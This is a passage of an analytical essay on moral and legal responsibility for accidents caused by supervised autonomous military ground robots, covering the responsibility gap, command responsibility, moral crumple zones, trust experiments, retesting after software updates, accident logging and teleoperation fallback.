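Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is clearly responsible for the killings by its child soldiers, along with the adults who helped him arm them. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it, just as it is negligent to hand a learner driver the keys and walk away. An officer who deploys a robot knowing that it is nearly but not fully competent is responsible for what it does.

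Although the officer did not choose the target, she chose to send a robot that might choose badly. That is a good reason to hold her responsible for any failure she could have foreseen. But it doesn't apply if she sent a well-tested robot on exactly the kind of mission it was built for and it did something nobody could have expected, because then she was not negligent.

For such cases, Simpson and Müller compare the robot with a bridge. The engineer must build the bridge to a required standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. An official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck collapses a five-ton bridge, the driver is responsible. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the worst rain in 300 years washes the bridge away, nobody is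 to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money. Likewise, public authorities must set a standard for the robot, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the robot only in the conditions the standard allows.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will then be nobody's fault, even if the robot attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. For this to hold, the robots must put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare this with a dam above a valley that floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

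This rejects Sparrow's requirement. A father who asks why his daughter died would learn that the robot met its standard. Simpson and Müller can soften this answer by separating responsibility from blame. In their example, a company that sells a malaria drug with rare side effects may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, although it did nothing wrong by selling the drug. An army could similarly owe the father money, an explanation and an apology without any individual being guilty. That seems better than blaming someone who doesn't deserve it, provided the army did keep the risk low.

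But it is hard to tell from one death whether the army did so. Suppose the standard allows one serious accident in 1,000 runs, and a robot hits a bystander within its first 40. If runs are independent, a robot that just meets the standard has about a 4% chance of an accident that early, since $1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 0.04$. The accident is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the robot fell short of the standard. If the army has 50 of these robots and each makes 40 runs, the chance of at least one accident is about 86%. An inquiry that looks only at the robot that hit someone could fault its unit for an accident that was likely to happen somewhere among the 50.

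Learned driving software makes the standard harder to write. An engineer can specify that a bridge must carry five tons at temperatures between −20 and +50 degrees, but nobody can list every condition in which a robot that learned from examples will choose badly. If the robot fails in front of a snow-filled ditch, the manufacturer may say that snow was outside the permitted conditions, and the commander may say that nobody told her. Simpson and Müller's scheme works only if somebody settled before the accident whether the robot was permitted to operate in snow.

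### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is to have someone agree beforehand to answer for what the robot does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept it before the robot goes out. Sparrow worries that it is unfair to punish a commanding officer for something she could not control. It is less unfair if she knew the risk and volunteered for it. A general who must accept responsibility for a robot also has a strong reason to refuse one she does not trust.

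The signer's standing matters because a junior operator cannot freely accept responsibility if her superior tells her to sign. Signing also does not remove anyone else's responsibility. If an engineer hid a steering fault that caused a crash, he is responsible for the crash even if a general has agreed to answer for it.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues instead that looking at the whole chain of command can solve the problem of determining responsibility. This fits how robots are deployed, since one officer sets the mission, another approves the robot for that kind of ground, and a third decides how many robots each supervisor will watch. But when many people each make a small mistake, it can seem that no one is at fault enough to be worth pursuing. The remedy is to ask what each person's job was and whether they did it, rather than simply dividing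 the blame for a death by the number of people involved.

### Command responsibility

The doctrine of command responsibility makes military commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' foreseeable violations of the law of war, even without evidence that the commander shared the subordinate's guilty state of mind (Jenks and Roff, 2022). For example, a captain who hears her soldiers joke about shooting prisoners and does nothing can be guilty if they later shoot some, because she should have known they might. Jenks and Roff think autonomous systems will force the doctrine to change.

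Command responsibility does not fit a robot easily. Spadaro, an international lawyer, points out that it presupposes a relationship between people, and a subordinate who has committed a crime and whom a court could punish. A robot is not such a subordinate, and controlling a weapon is different from controlling a soldier. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how an autonomous system will behave, which makes it hard to say what they should have known.

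A commander must still answer for her own decisions despite these obstacles. If she sends a robot into a crowd, she has done something wrong herself, and holding her responsible doesn't require treating the robot as her subordinate. The lack of an applicable doctrine matters more when her decision to send the robot was sound but she then ignored signs that something was going wrong. Spadaro thinks the doctrine is still useful in such cases as a guide to a superior's supervisory duties.

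Lack of expertise is also only a partial excuse. A captain does not need to understand neural networks to learn from a report that her robot drove at two people last week. A report about another unit's robot can be just as good a warning, because the robots share software. What she should have known therefore depends on which reports the army sends her, and if it withholds accident reports, she is less to blame and the army is more to blame.

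Most accidents with a robot that only drives would not be war crimes. If a wingman runs over a villager because it mistook him for a bush, the question is usually whether somebody was careless, and the doctrine of command responsibility is little help in answering it.

### The moral crumple zone

According to the responsibility-gap argument, nobody will properly be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens when people hold someone responsible anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

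One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

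In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage people to blame the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as human error.

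The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is the case most like a ground robot. Video showed the safety driver glancing down just before the impact. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators later reported that the car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the automatic braking built into the car, a Volvo, was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

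The operators made real mistakes in all three cases, and Elish doesn't deny it. She argues that people treated those mistakes as nearly the whole explanation. She chose the cases because they illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. She also describes a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public.

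Elish's cases seem to contradict the experiments in which people readily put some blame on an autonomous robot, but the difference may be due to what people knew. Furlough's readers learned from the start that the robot was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it, while television viewers saw a woman looking at her lap. If this is right, a supervisor is most at risk of being blamed in the first days after an accident, when people can see who was at the controls but the software has not yet been examined.

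A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can exist in the same accident, when nobody deserves punishment but the operator is punished anyway. Sparrow also saw this danger. He argues that an army using autonomous weapons must be unfair either to the dead, by holding nobody responsible, or to the officer, by punishing someone who doesn't deserve it.

### What the supervisor could have done

A teleoperator who drives a robot into a bystander has usually chosen its direction and speed, and she could have stopped if she could not see properly. Her excuses are a bad picture, a delayed signal or a machine that did not obey. When an autonomous robot hits someone, its supervisor has usually failed to step in. To judge her, an inquiry has to ask whether she had any warning, time to act on it, a working stop button and the authority to press it.

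A supervisor can react promptly, do everything right and still have too little time to prevent an accident. Suppose a robot moving at 4 metres per second turns towards a man 20 metres away. The supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice and 1.5 seconds to decide and press the stop button, and the signal takes 1 second to arrive. In those 4.5 seconds the robot covers 18 metres. If it needs 3 more metres to brake, it hits him. A teleoperator would not have needed the 2 seconds to notice the turn, because she would have made it herself.

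At half the speed, the robot covers 9 metres before it brakes and needs only about 0.75 metres more to stop, because braking distance falls with the square of speed. It stops with 10 metres to spare. So whoever set the speed limit decided whether the supervisor could prevent the accident, and the choice of how many robots she would watch had a similar influence. If she divides her attention equally among four screens, three times out of four she is looking at another robot when this one turns.

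A supervisor can still be responsible if she left her post, ignored an alarm, or sent the robot over ground she knew it could not handle. She may have made her mistake an hour before the accident, in which case investigators who review only the last five seconds of video will miss it or find the wrong fault. A teleoperator who took the left track in front of the farmhouse would have to explain why she chose it, whereas a supervisor would have to explain only why she let the robot take it, and could reasonably answer that it looked no worse than the right one.

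The bomb-disposal habit of questioning the operator's skill first is therefore a poor guide under supervised autonomy. Results can reveal little about a supervisor's skill, because she may have no chance to prevent a failure, and the robot can run well for months without her doing anything. Suppose a supervisor reports that the robot has started turning towards people, and her captain orders her to send it out again. If it then hits somebody before she can stop it, her skill has very little to do with the accident, and the captain should answer for it.

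## What follows for fielding robotic wingmen

A supervisor's ability to prevent an accident depends largely on what the army did before sending the robot out: how it tested the software, what it told her about the robot's limits, and what it put on her screen. Armies are now making these decisions for real vehicles, although most combat experience with ground robots comes from machines that people drove remotely.

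### Ground robots in late 2026

Ukraine routinely uses ground robots, whose jobs include surveillance, mine laying, resupply, casualty evacuation and acting as remote-controlled bombs (Ryan, 2026, *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*). In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small attack drones. Some of the robots cleared mines or fired machine guns, but all needed human operators. In September 2026, Ukraine revealed Operation Vivaldi, a campaign around Lyman that Ryan cites as an example of ground robots fighting within larger combined forces. He groups autonomous, semi-autonomous and remote-controlled machines together, so the scale of their use does not show how much the robots decide.

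American ground robots operate more autonomously, but mostly in trials. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested ways to breach obstacles, which means opening a lane through mines, wire or ditches while an enemy watches. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the equipment included autonomous trucks, robotic breaching payloads and an anti-drone turret that fired only with a human's authorisation. In July, the Army had chosen four companies to build breaching robots that work beyond the operator's line of sight. It plans to assess the breaching unit in early 2027.

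*ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that ARX Robotics successfully demonstrated its ground vehicles at Project Convergence, the Army's series of modernisation experiments. A successful demonstration shows that a vehicle can do a task under the conditions the organisers chose, but not how often it would fail in a month of ordinary use.

The test closest to a team of robotic wingmen took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in mid-October. Four DARPA ground vehicles crossed rolling country together in search of an enemy, then detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, a human operator had to approve every engagement.

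The Army wants to move quickly from such tests to equipping units. In October it announced a new command for autonomous systems, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include autonomous combat vehicles and breaching. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners face near-term deadlines. The practices soldiers will use with these vehicles are therefore taking shape before anyone has much experience with them.

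### Driving and choosing targets

Driving and choosing targets are separate abilities, and a good record in one is weak evidence of skill in the other. A crew that has watched a wingman cross fields safely for six months has learned almost nothing about whether it can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

At Fort Knox, the software also did part of the targeting, because the operator could approve only the threats that the vehicles had found. Her approval protects against false alarms, since she can look at the picture and see that a reported threat is a tractor. It protects much less against omissions. If the software fails to report a family sheltering behind the target, she may approve the shot without knowing they are there. She also has less time for each decision when there are more vehicles. If each of the four reports a possible target every two minutes, she has thirty seconds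 to decide on each one.

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This view makes sense for a supervisor, since the software may have narrowed her choice to a yes or no.

A person's role in the decision may also depend on policy rather than on what the machine can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons US forces field as semi-autonomous could act fully autonomously, and are limited purely by policy. A new order could let such a weapon choose its targets without changing anything the crew can see.

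### What US policy requires

The main US rules for armed robots are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this means people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand.

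The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and retesting when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Training for operators and commanders must cover what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, and the controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand.

These rules have gaps that matter for wingmen. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can still waive some of the senior reviews an autonomous weapon would otherwise need, and that key terms remain ambiguous. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, even autonomous ones, so its rules on retesting and training don't apply to a robotic supply truck, although the truck can kill a villager by driving into him.

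The 2023 text may not stay in force for long. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Tan still treated the update as pending. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the order. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire against US troops and whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. With yearly reviews, a unit will have to check which version applies to its robots.

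The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. If a robotic wingman has a clean record on dry tracks, that is evidence that it is reliable in those conditions, but poor evidence that it is robust.

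### Practising with the robot in a game

Training with real vehicles is expensive, so Naval Postgraduate School researchers used a computer game for the Camp Lejeune experiment, in which Marines taught a virtual robot to clear rooms. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures missing from the press account.

Of the 40 infantry Marines who took part, 19 used the game to "train" the software that would supposedly drive their robot, and 21 used it to learn what a ready-made robot could do. Each Marine then chose between driving the real robot by remote control and letting it search a building by itself. Whatever he chose, he got the "autonomous" version, and he had to count blocks on a screen while it worked. The researchers recorded how often he looked up at the robot's camera feed.

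| Measure | Trained the robot | Learned about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| Trust afterwards, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Glances at the robot's picture | 37.2 | 36.6 |

None of these differences was significant. The sample was small, so a modest effect is possible, but a large gain in trust looks unlikely. The published test statistics imply that the figures labelled as standard deviations for trust are standard errors. If so, the 95% range for the effect of training the robot runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3.

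The Marines who trained the robot spent 28% longer in the game. Yurkovich and colleagues suggest that people value what they have helped to make, and that the longer time, along with the difference in choices, may indicate a preference for robots that users train. But teaching a robot may take longer than learning about one, which would make the extra time a drawback.

The experiment cannot show whether playing a game is better than not playing one, because both groups played. It also did not test autonomy, because a researcher secretly drove the robot. For the first group, he imitated how each Marine had played. The Marines therefore never saw the odd mistakes that learned software makes, which are the most important thing for practice to teach.

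Yurkovich and colleagues would go further and have each Marine keep developing his own version of the software, carry it on a small device and load it into a robot from a shared pool. He would then have familiar software even if the robot changed. But each version would need its own test runs. By the earlier count, an army needs 85 clean runs to accept a robot for an empty field, so it would need 3,400 if 40 squads each trained a different version. On the other hand, one flaw would be less likely to stop all 40 robots on the same day. A reasonable compromise is to let squads adjust preferences, such as how far ahead the robot drives, and keep the software that recognises obstacles the same for everybody.

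### An outage that nobody explained

Explaining a robot's limits in advance takes much less work than building a game. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Bristol, England, that gives some idea of what happens without such an explanation. The experiment studied "swift trust", the provisional trust that people give to teammates they have just met.

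In December 2023, 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter each inspected a mock building for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. They used a tablet to scan codes on the pipework, earning one point for an undamaged pipe and five for a damaged one, which required calling a robot over to help. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls from the third minute to the sixth but continued their rounds. During that time, the tablet displayed a warning about a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot saw that it was "unavailable".

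| Average per person | Normal communications | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Scans done alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Scans done with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

After the inspection, people who had been through the outage trusted the robots significantly less than the others. The main test treats the before and after ratings as coming from 44 people instead of 22, but a sounder comparison of the changes in ratings shows a difference in the same direction. Ratings of the robots' integrity, and of whether they acted as part of the team, worsened significantly in the outage group.

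Trust dropped more than reliance did. The groups did not differ significantly in how many scans they did with a robot, probably because people needed a robot to earn the five points. Similarly, the bomb-disposal technicians kept using robots they distrusted.

Some participants said their trust partly returned when the robots began to answer again. One went back to "half trust", but another said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Milivojevic and colleagues asked people to rate their trust only before and after the whole inspection, so the evidence for this recovery comes from what people remembered in interviews.

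Some participants took the silence to mean that the robots were rude or selfish, and others thought the robots were busy with something more important. One first suspected a signal fault, then began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. Two experimenters were driving the robots by remote control, and no participant said they suspected this.

A robot that finishes its round when the link drops may be doing what its designers intended. A crew that knows this beforehand has less reason to think the robot has abandoned them. The Bristol experiment did not test such a briefing, but adding a third group with the same outage and a one-minute warning that it might happen would test it.

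A briefing can also mislead. Webb and Hunt, who both worked on the Bristol experiment, recommend telling teams in advance how a robot makes decisions and where it may fail. They cite research in which what people were told about a chatbot changed how trustworthy they found it. This is evidence that briefings affect trust, but a false briefing might affect it just as much. A useful briefing contains claims the crew can check, for example that the robot stops at painted lines or can't see a ditch under snow. No such list is complete for learned software, and the crew needs to know that too, or they may assume that anything not listed is safe.

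### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt recommend keeping trust good enough for the task at hand, which Hunt and other colleagues described in 2023 as "satisficing" trust. Much research on trust instead looks for ways to restore it after a robot makes a mistake. A slow robot mapping an empty building needs little trust, so it can work by itself, but an unreliable one near civilians should hand over some control. The team agrees on these rules before the mission, including what triggers a change of control mode, so that nobody has to invent them under pressure.

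This is an improvement on trying to win back as much trust as possible. But trust can be sufficient for cooperation and still be mistaken. Suppose a task calls for a robot that succeeds 95% of the time. The right response depends on what the crew expects and on what the robot can really do:

| Crew expects | Robot achieves | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97% | Show the crew the evidence |
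| 85% | 85% | Change the control mode or the task |
| 97% | 85% | Warn the crew, and change the control mode or the task |

The case in the last row is dangerous because the crew trusts the robot enough to go ahead. Webb and Hunt allow for this with what they call trust dampening, such as a timely warning that a task may be too hard for the robot. To know when to give the warning, somebody needs an estimate of the robot's success rate that does not rely on the crew's opinion.

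Webb and Hunt also propose measuring trust through behaviour during the mission, because people can't fill in questionnaires under fire. Possible signs of low trust include manual overrides, close monitoring and keeping a distance from the robot. In the Bristol experiment, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This finding is interesting but comes from only 22 people, and Webb and Hunt call for more research on such measures.

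An override is an ambiguous sign of falling trust. A supervisor may override the robot because she has seen a ditch or, like one of the CSIRO operators, because she is in a bad mood. In the proposed system, a robot that detected falling trust could respond with an apology, an explanation or a promise. If the supervisor had good reason for the override, trying to repair her trust would push it in the wrong direction. It would be safer to log the override, find out who was right, and try to repair trust only if the robot was right.

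### Retesting and retraining after an update

The Pentagon's directive requires an armed system to be tested again after it changes through learning. The White House memorandum covers updates from outside, requiring that no company be able to materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Neither rule ensures that the crew hears about the change.

Full retesting is slow. Where people stand beside the track, the earlier calculation requires 239 clean runs. Four robots that each make five runs a day need twelve days to complete them. If the manufacturer sends a new version every month, retesting takes up about 40% of the time.

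Part of the old record can be kept if the army has stored what the robot sensed on earlier runs. Engineers can feed those recordings to the new software and see where it chooses differently. Let $d$ be the share of runs on which the two versions differ at any point. On the other runs they do the same thing and fail equally often. At worst, the new version fails on every run where it differs, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d.$$

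Suppose the old version completed 300 runs without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%. The engineers then replay 1,000 recorded runs, and the versions differ on ten. Allowing for chance, $d$ could be as high as 1.7%. Adding the two bounds puts the new version's failure rate below about 2.7%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. That meets the 3.5% limit for the empty field but not the 1.25% limit for working beside people.

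The method works only if the recordings resemble future runs. If nobody recorded a run over snow, the replay will not show what the new version does on snow. But the replay also shows what to teach the crew. The ten runs on which the versions differ would make a short, relevant lesson, and the supervisor could watch them in less time than it takes to repeat a course.

Yurkovich and colleagues would let a robot adopt newly learned behaviour only after a human has used a pause in operations or a rest period to watch the behaviour in a virtual environment and approve it. This would keep the user informed, but it is a weak test. If the new behaviour causes a failure on one run in 100, someone who watches ten runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. A squad leader's approval should therefore come after the engineers' tests, and it shouldn't make him answerable for a fault he had little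 chance of finding.

### Showing who or what is in control

People cannot reliably tell whether a robot is teleoperated or autonomous by watching it. The Bristol participants mistook two teleoperated robots for autonomous ones. On a battlefield, a soldier might make the opposite mistake and step in front of an autonomous vehicle, expecting a driver to see him.

A vehicle can drive itself while a person controls its gun, so a single light or label may not be enough to show who is in control. The supervisor's screen should show separately who or what is choosing the route, setting the speed and authorising fire, and when any of these is about to change. Webb and Hunt suggest lights or sounds for people near the robot, and want robots to signal uncertainty to their teammates.

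The Bristol participants could not tell from the status message "unavailable" whether the robot had failed, was busy or had never received the call. A message such as "No link; finishing round; back in three minutes" would have answered most of their questions.

A light that shows friendly soldiers who is driving also reveals the vehicle's position to the enemy, so crews might need to switch it off at night or use one that only their own equipment can detect. If a robot signals every small uncertainty, its supervisor will soon ignore the signals. Designers can check whether the warnings come at the right times by counting how often the supervisor needed to act after a warning and how often without one.

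### Recording what the robot chose

People don't reliably remember what a robot did. One Bristol participant recalled the blue robot moving at almost half the speed of the red one, though the two had identical hardware and drove at much the same speed.

Yurkovich and colleagues want robots to record what they sense and do, so that a squad can use the data to review a mission. Webb and Hunt add simulations of what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, and would compare what each person did with the rules the team had agreed on. That comparison could help show whether the machine failed, a person departed from the plan, or the plan was bad.

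The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would require autonomous weapons to keep a record of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The proposal is not law, and those records would not show why an armed wingman drove over somebody it had never targeted.

To judge a supervisor fairly, investigators need to know what she could see and do. The record should include the picture and warnings on her screen, the time of each command, the state of the link, the speed limit and who set it, and the software version. It should also mark every takeover, so that a failure she prevented is not counted as the robot's success. In the first days after an accident, quick access to these data could protect her from becoming a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little control over.

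Records can also do harm. If superiors question a soldier every time she takes over from the robot, she may wait too long the next time. The army can reduce this risk by keeping routine reviews separate from disciplinary inquiries, though it may not be able to do so after a death. An enemy who captures the robot may also learn the unit's routes from its data, unless the data are encrypted or sent home instead of stored, which requires a link the robot may not have.

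### Keeping teleoperation as a fallback

The proposed Senate rules would require a fail-safe way to take manual control. A human driver can free a robot that has stopped in front of a harmless painted line, recognise a situation that is new to the software, and make the decisions that Webb and Hunt would leave to people because they involve a conflict of values. Many soldiers also want the option, and at Camp Lejeune, 19 of the 40 Marines asked to drive the robot themselves.

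Jamming weakens the case for teleoperation as a fallback, because teleoperation needs a radio link. In their podcast *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines*, Hartman, Philips and Panter (2026) discuss operating without GPS or resilient communications as part of what it takes to field autonomous vehicles in combat. The link's average reliability can overstate how often the fallback will work. Suppose a robot gets stuck on ten runs in 100, and a human can free it whenever the link works. If the link works 90% of the time regardless of where the robot is, the human can free it on nine of those ten runs. But an enemy has good reason to jam the places where he has put obstacles. If the link works only 30% of the time there, the human can free it on three.

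The other objection is that operators will lose their skill at manual driving. This is inferred from how skills work in general, and how quickly robot operators would lose theirs is still unknown. But they would predictably get little practice. At the rate of the CSIRO operators in their cave runs, a supervisor would drive for less than four of every 100 hours of operation, and much of that may come when the robot is already in trouble. Regular manual driving in training would help, as long as it includes sudden takeovers with a poor picture, but it would take up hours that supervisors could otherwise spend learning where the software fails.

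A robot needs something safe to do when no human can take over. It might stop, return to the last place where it had a signal, or finish its task. Stopping is sensible beside a crowd but dangerous in a minefield lane with other vehicles behind. The commander should choose which of these it will do before the mission, and the crew should know the choice.

Teleoperation is worth keeping for work near a bomb, for freeing stuck robots and for decisions that a person ought to make. But having it as a backup doesn't justify approving a robot that doesn't drive safely by itself, unless tests have shown that operators who haven't used the controls for weeks can take over successfully under jamming.
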